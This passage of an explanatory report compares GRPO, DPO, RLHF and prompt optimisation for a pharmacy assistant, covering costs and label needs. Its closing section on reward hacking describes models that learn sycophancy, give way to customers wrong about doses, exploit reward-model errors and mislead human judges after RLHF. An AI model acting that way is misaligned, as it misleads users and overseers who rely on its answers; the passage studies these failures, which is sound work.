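where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearer limit. If ε is 0.2, a token of the best reply can contribute at most 1.2 · 1.41 = 1.70, so making it more than 20% more likely gains nothing further from this batch. For the worst reply, nothing more is gained once a token is 20% less likely. The limit applies only to gains. If the update makes a token of the worst reply 50% more likely by accident, the full loss of 1.5 · 1.41 counts, and training pushes back. GRPO inherits this clipping from PPO.

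Comparing replies only within a group suits a Bradley-Terry reward model, because its scores for replies about insulin and replies about sun cream are on different scales. But dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences within a group. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same four advantages as before, so if reviewers would see no difference between the replies, training reinforces the reward model's noise as strongly as it would a real difference.

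The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* also averages over the tokens of each reply before it averages over replies, so long and short replies count equally. A token in a 400-token reply therefore has a quarter of the influence of a token in a 100-token reply, and training discourages each token of a bad reply less when the reply is long.

If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group does not help train the policy. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO, along with the computing needed to generate fresh groups. With a yes-or-no reward and groups of four, the expected share of wasted groups is 25% when 30% of replies succeed, 81% when 95% succeed, and 96% when 1% succeed. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, which describes a service that uses GRPO, recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning if rewards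 are always zero and says that more training may be unnecessary if they already exceed 95%.

GRPO's full objective includes the KL penalty, but *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set its coefficient β to zero. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks a mathematical answer than when a reward model scores tone. Without it, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near the replies that the reward model can score reliably.

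### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution to the RLHF objective can also be read backwards. If each reward determines a best policy, then each policy implies a reward for which it would be the best. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x)

Two answers to the same question share the same β · ln Z(x), so the term that nobody could calculate cancels from the difference between their rewards, which is all that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. Write y_w for the answer that the reviewer chose and y_l for the other. The chance of that choice is then the logistic function of

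d = β · ln(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · ln(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

where the policy in training, π_θ, has taken the place of π*. DPO minimises the average of ln(1 + e^−d) over the pairs. This is the loss for fitting a reward model, except that the scores now come from the policy's own probabilities.

The two routes agree in the wrong-dose example. For the best policy at β = 0.5, d = 0.5 · ln(0.65/0.2) − 0.5 · ln(0.35/0.8) = 1, the reward difference the example started with. Reviewers whose choices follow the formula would pick the correction 73% of the time, and DPO trained on enough of their choices would also give the correction a probability of 65%.

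At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so d is 0 for every pair. Training then raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

In the original DPO experiments, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, and did at least as well at writing summaries and single replies. A sentiment classifier and GPT-4 did most of the judging, and the models had at most 6 billion weights. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

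DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs instead of fresh rollouts, so nothing scores what the policy writes as it changes. Suppose the reference model agrees with the customer 70% of the time, corrects the dose 20% of the time and says something else 10% of the time. Training could lower agreement to 14% and correction to 15%. With β at 0.5, the loss for the pair would fall from 0.69 to 0.42 even though the correction, which is the preferred reply, had become less likely, because the probability of agreement fell proportionally further. Other replies would now make up 71% of the total, and no reviewer has compared them with anything. In RLHF, those replies would appear among the rollouts and the reward model would score them.

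The penalty also fails to restrain the policy when all the labels agree. If every reviewer prefers the correction, the loss keeps falling as d grows, and the policy moves towards correcting every time, whatever β is. Pairs with only one label each always look unanimous. Developers can limit this effect by stopping training early, but they have to decide when to stop.

The pharmacy would also have no separate scorer for best-of-n or for flagging bad replies. It could rank answers to the same question by β · ln(π_θ/π_ref), but that would require running two full language models, the trained policy and the reference model. If another model wrote the answers in the preference pairs, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the chosen answers first, so that the reference model is closer to the one that wrote them.

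### Training on the wrong-dose complaint

Training the model's weights can reward the assistant for holding firm only when the customer is wrong about a dose, without anyone having to describe how to recognize the customer's mistake.

The pharmacy could collect questions in which a customer objects to the assistant's first answer, with the customer mistaken in half of them and right in the other half. The prompt includes the dosage table. A program gives a reply 1 if it ends with the dose in the table and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, in a group of four replies to a mistaken customer, three keep the correct dose and one changes it to the customer's. The three correct replies each get an advantage of 0.58, and the other gets −1.73. If the customer is right and only one of the four replies repeats the assistant's mistake, that reply gets the −1.73. A policy that always keeps its first answer,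 or always accepts the customer's, gets a reward of 0 on half of the questions, so it has to check the table to do well on both halves.

In its guide, OpenAI lists medical diagnosis from a patient's history and written guidelines among the tasks that suit this training. It asks customers to confirm that experts working separately reach the same answer, as pharmacists should for most doses. It also warns against tasks that a model can pass by guessing. A program that only checked whether the reply agreed with the customer would reward a random guess half the time, so checking the dose itself is better.

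The pharmacy should keep the table in the prompt after training, because the assistant might otherwise rely on memorised doses that have gone out of date.

All this follows from how the method works, but a test might show that an instruction to look up the dose before agreeing or disagreeing does just as well. The pharmacy should try the instruction first, since it can delete an instruction that fails.

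### Side effects on other topics, variety and stability

An instruction can apply only to certain questions, but training changes weights that the assistant uses for everything. A policy that has learned to resist customers who disagree about doses may therefore also argue with a customer who says that a branch has closed.

Training a model to behave well in one subject can also improve its behaviour in others. Sulat, a website about AI models, reproduces posts that appear to come from OpenAI about training on realistic conversations to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. According to the posts, a model trained only on conversations about health also improved on tests of deception unrelated to health. With training across 12 fields, the model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations. A company's summary of its own tests is weak evidence, but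 it fits Lambert's view that RLHF carries over to new subjects. Unwanted traits can also spread across topics, as when a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

The pharmacy therefore needs to test the model on subjects that the training did not cover, and finding no failures is only partly reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

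Variety is easy to lose because the best policy can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in frequency. Suppose two replies are equally warm and were equally common before training, but the reward model scores one 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the best policy gives that reply e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. Customers might find that most replies open with the same sentence of sympathy. If the scores were equal, the replies would stay equally common. With β at zero, the best policy would always give the higher-scoring reply.

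*RePO* calls falling variety in the model's replies a common drawback of GRPO. The loss of variety also slows training, since four nearly identical replies earn nearly identical rewards. It makes best-of-n less useful after training too, because the replies to choose from differ so little.

Training can also go wrong partway through. AWS tells customers to watch for average rewards that stall below 0.15 and for rewards that vary more and more. If the reward rises on the training questions but falls on held-out ones, the policy is overfitting to the training questions. It is best to save copies of the weights during training and release the one that did best on held-out questions. OpenAI's service lets a customer stop at a chosen copy, while Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* says that Google's service deploys a model based on the last copy.

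### How developers combine kinds of reward

Large developers use several of these methods on the same model. Lambert's 2025 textbook describes three kinds of training that follow the initial training on general text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions and use the right format. Training on preferences shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the newest of the three, improves performance in areas like mathematics. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* calls GRPO the workhorse of this last kind of training.

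A model can also supply the preferences by judging answers against a written principle. Rafailov and colleagues describe early work of this sort, in which a written rubric was the only human guidance. A constitution or specification serves the same function but is much longer, and sets out how a developer wants its model to behave.

Anthropic says that it trained Claude Opus 4.7 substantially after the initial stage to match the values in Claude's constitution. The model's training data included material written by other models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists synthetic text, mathematical data, and "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". Anthropic was therefore still using comparisons between answers in 2026, though "preference data" can refer to the choices of people or of models. The posts on Sulat suggest that OpenAI also uses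 reinforcement learning to shape both character and skill.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an order for the work. It ran RLHF first and then trained on checkable tasks, one field at a time.

OpenAI's guide gives a small worked example of combining rewards. An assistant answers questions about a fictional company's security and returns a verdict (yes, no or needs review) with an explanation. A program checks the verdict against the correct one. A second model reads the company's policy and scores the explanation from 0 to 1, using written descriptions of what should score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each part counts for half of the reward.

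Under this formula, a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation scores 0.5, the same as a correct verdict with a worthless one. The pharmacy could use the same parts, but it would still have to reject any reply with a wrong dose. A reward model could then score the tone of the remaining replies, and a model given the pharmacy's written policy could judge whether their explanations are sound.

### What outside customers can train

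A pharmacy that rents a model can train it only if the provider allows it, and in October 2026 the providers differ a lot.

OpenAI is closing its training service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never trained a model there lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a trained model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's reinforcement training works only on o4-mini, which OpenAI will shut down on 23 October 2026, along with the versions that customers have trained. In April, Microsoft (2026) was still extending its own service for training o4-mini, which let customers use GPT-4.1 models as graders.

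Google, by contrast, lets customers train Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by reinforcement learning, using their own reward function, which can be a program or another model. The training produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones. Customers can also train Gemini 3.5 Flash on preference pairs, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning*. A forum post about the previous generation, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, identifies the method as DPO and recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first.

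Anthropic's own service is more restrictive. In April 2026, its API did not offer fine-tuning, although customers could ask their contact at the company about it. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced supervised fine-tuning of one small model through Amazon, using pairs of prompts and ideal answers. With this method, the pharmacy could train the model on its reviewers' corrections, but not on their comparisons or a reward.

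Customers have the most freedom with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Amazon's Bedrock service offers reinforcement training for two of them, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, and for Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announces support for models with 1.5 billion to 120 billion weights, which customers can train with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* supports models as large as Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights.

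Even with an open-weight model, the pharmacy starts from weights that already reflect the developer's choices about tone, caution and other behavior. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to that starting model. If the developer's training made the model too quick to agree with people, a large β will preserve some of that tendency unless the pharmacy's reward is strong enough to overcome it.

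## How much data and money each method needs

The pharmacy's 600 comments are more than enough to write a few instructions, but most kinds of training need thousands of judgements. Before paying for more feedback, the pharmacy needs to know how much each method uses and how much it improves the answers.

### One expert and several methods

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested several methods on the same two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and planned the best first experiment. No program can check either kind of work, so a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, critiquing each story or plan and scoring it from 0 to 100.

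To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained both small models directly on the expert's scores with GRPO. This used on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. No human expert could judge that many, so they measured each cheaper method by the share of this gain it achieved, the performance gap recovered:

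(score with the cheaper method − score before training) / (score after direct training − score before training)

A method that raises the story score by 13 points, for example, recovers a third of the gap.

One cheaper method, prompt optimisation, used the critiques to rewrite the small model's instructions. The others used a copy of the small model as a generative reward model, here called the grader, to score answers during reinforcement learning. They used the expert's judgements to improve the grader and check the training.

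| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | 0% | 25% |
| Training with a grader that uses the expert's instructions, unrevised | 8% | 39% |
| Training with a grader whose rubric comes from the critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Training with a grader fine-tuned on the critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
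| Training directly on the expert's scores | 100% by definition | 100% by definition |

With more data, the fine-tuned grader also recovered the whole gap on stories, using a third as many judgements as direct training. Ye and Benton conclude that the best performance on these tasks requires changing the weights. Prompt optimisation had fewer judgements to work with (hundreds to thousands), but the rubric method did better on stories with about 3,000.

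### Where the judgements go

The rubric method works in rounds:

1. The small model writes new answers, and the expert judges them.
2. A strong model reads ten of the answers with their critiques and writes a rubric for the grader. It repeats this to produce 20 rubrics for the stories or 10 for the plans.
3. A program measures how well the grader agrees with the expert under each rubric, on 800 to 960 other answers, and combines the three best versions.
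4. The small model trains on the grader's scores for 50 steps.
5. The expert judges 100 new answers. If their scores have fallen by more than one standard deviation, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise training continues from step 4.

Each rubric takes only ten critiques to write, so most of the expert's work goes into choosing between rubrics and checking that training still helps. A team that budgets only for the critiques will run short. Revising the rubric after the first round helped little, because the grader's judgement became harder to correct once the small model had trained against it.

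Fine-tuning the grader took more data at the start. With too few examples, the story grader agreed with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning. The lightest version started with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 at each update.

A grader trained only on scores, without the written critiques, began to reward worse stories within 200 training steps, even though it had as many judgements as the largest version. Ye and Benton also trained a grader without the scores. They showed it each critique, had it write its own assessment, and trained it to write that assessment without seeing the critique, a technique called context distillation. This worked as well as training on critiques and scores together. The result is better evidence for the value of written feedback than the experiment by Abadal Lloret and colleagues, whose model gained nothing from free-form comments. But these critiques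 were long and detailed, and a grader would learn much less from a customer's "wrong".

The timing of the feedback mattered too. When Ye and Benton restarted the story training, a grader trained only on judgements of the original model's stories did not recover the full gap, while graders updated with judgements of later stories did. This is a reason to keep collecting new labels during the RLHF loop.

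All these percentages are gains in scores from the same Claude model that supplied the feedback. Its scores for a single story varied by 4 to 5 points, but Ye and Benton acknowledge that it is a simplified stand-in for a human expert. They ran each method only once or twice. For Haiku, the revised rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions, which suggests that a stronger grader needs less guidance. Even with the original instructions, someone has to find when training stops helping, and Ye and Benton used the expert for that.

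If a pharmacist spent five minutes on each critique, 3,000 critiques would take 250 hours. Direct training on stories would need 50 times as many examples, which would take 12,500 hours at the same rate.

### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, found that on Qwen3 8B, GEPA's prompts beat GRPO on five of six tasks and scored about 6 points higher on average across all six.

| Task | Before | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
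|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that draw on several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer, finding the documents needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025, contest mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
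| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

According to the paper's abstract, GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, and it compares the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its final prompt with all the rollouts GRPO used. It leaves out the rollouts GEPA then used to search for a better prompt without finding one. Counting all rollouts for both methods, GEPA used about 6 times fewer on average.

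GEPA used most of its rollouts to compare prompts on the selection set. It reached its best result with only 79 to 737 rollouts on the questions it learned from. Ye and Benton's rubric method also used more data for checking than for learning.

Running GEPA on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini cost only $86. However, a very small budget may not be enough to improve the prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs with a budget of 250. With a budget of 1,000, that happened in only 5% of runs, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

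### Why the two studies disagree

The difference is partly due to the tasks. In HotpotQA and HoVer, the model has to search for documents, and an instruction such as "look for the wider region" helps with many questions. It's hard to think of an instruction that would make a small model write good stories. Contest mathematics is closer to story writing in this respect, and GRPO did better on it.

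The methods also learned from different information. For HoVer, GEPA received the names of the documents the model had failed to find, while GRPO received only a numerical score. In Ye and Benton's study, the critiques also influenced the weights, through the fine-tuned grader. Some of the apparent advantage of prompts over training in the GEPA paper may therefore come from using comments instead of scores.

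Training budgets differed too. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 500 steps, with 12 attempts at each of four questions per step, and trained only a small adapter for most of the comparison. This raised the average by only 3.7 points, a gain that was easy for GEPA to beat. When they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, GEPA kept a similar lead. Ye and Benton trained for much longer and used the result as their standard of success.

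*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews such comparisons and reaches a similar view. Prompting may win after few rollouts because it gets richer feedback or because the task suits a short instruction, while reinforcement learning may win because it finds behaviour that the prompt search missed. The results can also depend on which models are used and how researchers count computation. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of the experiments varies these factors one at a time.

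An operator can also combine prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), reinforcement learning alone scored 16.4% on HoVer-hard. Running GEPA on the trained model raised the score to 19.3%, and alternating between GEPA and reinforcement learning during training raised it to 21.2%. When the researchers gave the model from the alternating run a prompt optimised for the original weights, its score fell to 17.9%. A team that retrains a model should therefore also budget for a new prompt search.

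For the pharmacy, the allergy rule resembles the tasks on which GEPA did well, and tone resembles the stories. The dose complaint is harder to classify, because an instruction to check the table might be enough to fix it.

### What the cheapest figures leave out

Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025) claim far greater savings than GEPA's. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, they improved a model's performance on contest mathematics for about $18, compared with about $10,000 for ReTool, a reinforcement learning method. Their method has a model attempt each problem five times, compare the successful attempts with the failed ones, and write down what made the difference. These lessons are added to the prompt, and the model's weights stay fixed. They used 100 problems in three rounds, with correct answers as the feedback instead of human comments.

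Cai and colleagues spent far less than ReTool and reached a higher final score, but the higher score came mostly from starting with a better model. They spent $18 to raise DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 AIME problems. ReTool started with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B, and raised it from 29.6% to 67.0%. When Cai and colleagues applied their method to a model of similar size, Qwen3-32B, its score rose only from 29.1% to 33.5%.

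The $18 also leaves out the cost of solving problems afterward. DeepSeek with the lessons cost about $0.02 per problem, and the trained ReTool model cost about $0.005 on rented computers. ReTool's higher fixed cost would pay for itself after (10,000 − 18)/(0.02 − 0.005), or about 665,000 problems, but only if the rented computers stay busy. They cost $2 an hour and can solve 400 problems an hour, so with fewer than 100 problems an hour, DeepSeek would also be cheaper per problem.

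*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim for JitRL, a method for agents that use websites. JitRL stores what the agent did in each situation and how well it turned out, as judged by a language model rather than a person. When a similar situation arises, it uses those records to estimate the advantage A of each possible action, multiplies the action's probability by e^(βA), and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This has the same form as the solution to the RLHF objective, except that a larger β now means a weaker penalty. JitRL makes this adjustment while the agent is working, without training any weights.

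Li and colleagues put the cost of JitRL at $290 and the cost of WebRL, which trains the model's weights, at about $9,900. The $290 covers both running the agent and its learning, and running an agent that learned nothing cost $200. The $9,900 covers 154 hours of training on 16 processors, at $64 an hour for all 16, but not the cost of running the trained model. The two methods also used different models in the main comparison, where JitRL completed 60.0% of the test tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and WebRL completed 46.1% with Llama 3.1 70B. When both used the Llama model and learned from the same training tasks, WebRL did better.

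| Method with Llama 3.1 70B | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 12.7% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.0% | $640 |
| JitRL | 40.9% | $200 |
| WebRL | 46.1% | $9,900 |

JitRL achieved about 84% of WebRL's gain at 2% of the cost. It outperformed WebRL when there was little experience to learn from. Li and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model five attempts at each test task, and it completed 33.0% of the tasks with JitRL and 27.3% with WebRL.

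Tests on the text adventure game *Zork I* show how much comparisons between methods depend on the effort put into tuning the rival method. In the original comparison, Qwen3-32B averaged 42.1 points with JitRL and 16.2 with GRPO. After Li and colleagues tried other settings, GRPO reached 40.7, almost level with JitRL, but it had used 3,200 attempts at the game, while JitRL had used 50.

The dollar amounts are also based on very different prices for computing. Cai and colleagues assumed $0.50 per processor-hour, while Li and colleagues assumed $4. ReTool's 20,000 processor-hours would cost $80,000 at the higher price, though the processors may not be comparable.

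### How many labels, and at what price

Early RLHF projects used large amounts of human labour. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, so the total was roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023.

Recent methods aim to use far fewer labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report that fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same performance as ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Their system at Google DeepMind updates the reward model and the language model as choices arrive, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to select the most informative answers for comparison. By extrapolation, they expect the advantage to grow to a thousandfold at one million labels. The abstract does not specify whether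 people made the choices, and simulated choices would be easier to learn from.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes another way to save human effort. A language model labels the data first, and a reward model trained on those labels helps find the ones that are probably wrong. People then correct only those labels. At the pharmacy, a model could label the easy pairs and leave the doubtful ones to a pharmacist. But choosing examples carefully doesn't always help. Ye and Benton gave their grader examples that were difficult for it, and the resulting rubrics were no better than those from random examples. They chose only a handful from about 100, which leaves less to gain than choosing from thousands.

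Public prices are scarce and come mostly from companies that sell the work. Digital Divide Data, one such company, says a general comparison costs from well under a dollar to several dollars, and medical or other expert judgements cost substantially more. AfterQuery, another, cites estimates of several dollars for a high-quality comparison and says one reward model needs thousands of comparisons. Lambert gives no price per comparison, but at $5 each, the $500,000 contract he calls small would buy 100,000.

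The price of labels is only part of the expense. Lambert says buyers have to prepare their training systems and tests before the first delivery, or the data may go stale before they can use it. New customers may also wait longer, because vendors favour large or well-known customers. He reports that many new teams skip human data and use a model's judgements or a ready-made reward model instead.

### The pharmacy's break-even point

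The pharmacy can compare the cost of a longer prompt with the cost of training. Suppose its provider charges $2 per million input tokens and the assistant still answers 100,000 questions a month. Adding 1,500 tokens of instructions and worked examples to the prompt would add 150 million input tokens a month, which would cost $300, or $0.003 per question.

With best-of-4, the assistant writes three extra replies to each question. If all 400 tokens of an exchange counted as output, which slightly overstates the cost, the extra replies would add 120 million tokens, or $1,200, a month. Scoring would add $320 if the reward model read all four replies, each with its question, at the assistant's input price. A generative reward model that wrote 200 tokens about each reply would add another $800.

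If training takes 10,000 preference pairs at $5 each, the data would cost $50,000. The $5 price is the upper end of the range for general work, and pharmacists would probably charge more. Computing would add $10,000, about what the ReTool and WebRL runs cost. This estimate also assumes that the provider charges no more for the trained model and that training lets the pharmacy remove the 1,500 tokens.

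| | Paid once | Extra each month at 100,000 questions | Extra each month at 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tokens in the prompt | Staff time | $300 | $300,000 |
| Best-of-4, before scoring | $50,000 for the pairs | $1,200 | $1.2 million |
| RLHF | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |

Write F for the cost paid once and c for the extra cost per question, as before. Training becomes cheaper than the prompt after

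N = (F_training − F_prompt) / (c_prompt − c_training)

questions. Ignoring staff time, N is 60,000/0.003, or 20 million. At 100,000 questions a month, the pharmacy would wait almost 17 years. It will have changed models long before then, and a new model would need new training.

RLHF is much closer in cost to best-of-4, because best-of-4 needs a reward model too. The $50,000 for the pairs is therefore a reason to prefer a prompt to either method, but not to prefer best-of-4 to RLHF. If the pharmacy has already bought the pairs, RLHF costs only $10,000 more up front, for computing. It saves $0.012 per question, so it recovers the $10,000 after about 830,000 questions, or a little over eight months.

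At 100 million questions a month, training would recoup its cost in six days if it replaced the longer prompt, and in about six hours if it replaced best-of-4. A company of that size would need to worry far more about whether the training worked than about its price.

Prompt caching, the discount on recently processed text, makes training take longer to pay off. With the 82.6% saving seen with ACE, the pharmacy's 1,500 tokens would cost $52 a month, and training would take about 96 years to pay off. At 100 million questions, the tokens would cost $52,000 a month, and training would pay off in five weeks instead of six days. To get the discount, the pharmacy should put the fixed instructions at the start of the prompt, before anything that differs between customers. It may still pay the full price during quiet hours.

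Memory entries differ from question to question, so caching saves less money on them. But loading three of the pharmacy's comments with each question, as in the earlier example, would cost only $15 a month even at full price.

Labels make up most of the $60,000. If the pharmacy could cut the human labels to a tenth, as Asghari and colleagues' result might suggest, the pairs would cost $5,000 and the total would be $15,000. Training would then pay for itself against the uncached prompt after 5 million questions, or just over four years. However, Asghari and colleagues' saving came from a much larger project, and it may be smaller for one that starts with only 10,000 pairs.

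Running the trained model may also cost more than the table assumes. If the pharmacy rented the $2-an-hour computers that Cai and colleagues describe and kept them on all month, it would pay about $1,460. Its present provider would charge at most $700 a month, with $400 for the answers and $300 for the longer prompt, so at this volume the pharmacy would never recover the cost of training.

Finally, suppose the pharmacy had to repeat the whole $60,000 project every year to keep up with new models. That would cost $5,000 a month, as much as the extra prompt tokens would cost at about 1.7 million questions a month, or 9.6 million with caching. The pharmacy handles far fewer questions, so it would need a reason to train other than saving money, such as a complaint that no instruction has fixed.

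## Reward hacking and flattery under each method

Even when reviewers label honestly, RLHF can turn their slight preference for agreement into an assistant that usually gives way. Suppose that in 55% of pairs, the pharmacy's reviewers choose the reply that gives way to a customer arguing about a dose, because it reads as kinder. A Bradley-Terry reward model turns that preference into a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of giving way by e^(0.20/β). An assistant that gave way half the time before training would do so 55% of the time with β at 1, and 88% of the time with β at 0.1.

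Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring. Flattery, or sycophancy, is the form that human feedback most obviously encourages. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2023) reported that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between an answer's actual quality, a hurried person's judgment of it, and its reward model score. An answer can therefore exploit the reward model's mistakes in predicting reviewers' judgments or the reviewers' own mistakes. New labels can correct the reward model, but they still contain the reviewers' mistakes.

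### The over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

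Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and R the gain in the gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, R = d − 0.25d². The slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The gain there is 1, and it is back to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats.

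| Replies per question (n) | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

With these invented coefficients, the best of 60,000 replies is hardly better than the best of four, although the reward model scores it much higher. The curve is flat near its peak, so the pharmacy would lose little by stopping somewhat early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

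For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The coefficients in the two formulas were fitted separately, so using the same a and b in both would not give a fair comparison. In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may be a poor guide for the other. When the researchers compared the methods at equal reward-model scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

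Random error in the scores explains only part of this pattern. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing high-scoring answers then also favors answers whose errors raised their scores, so on average only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality would still keep rising, however. For it to fall, the errors must get worse among unusual answers. For example, a reward model may learn that warm replies contain some sympathy, and then give its highest score to a reply that contains only sympathy.

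### How much optimisation the data can support

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's comparisons and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods. A quadratic curve in d, the form Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting the objective for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

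Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more comparisons helped, but could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the upper limit on KL divergence in nats.

The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. Choosing the best of N answers moves the policy about ln N nats from the original, so a move of K nats can produce a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in the simplified model nothing is known about the rest, so the gain can't exceed that of picking the best of those 2M. Moving further than about ln M nats from the original policy then brings no benefit and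 risks over-optimisation.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 12%, since √(ln 100,000 / ln 10,000) = 1.12. It would also justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, which in best-of-n means sampling ten times as many replies per question.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-weight model. For the smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Because ln M explained 99.0%, that experiment alone can't separate the two logarithmic forms, though √ln M fitted the larger models' results better. No people judged the answers. The researchers reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the formula still needs to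 be tested in RLHF.

### Answers that convince judges

Wen and colleagues studied the second kind of error, in which people approve wrong answers. They trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. People judged whether each model was right, both before and after RLHF with PPO. The 35 people who judged the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The 10 programming students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

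| Task | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
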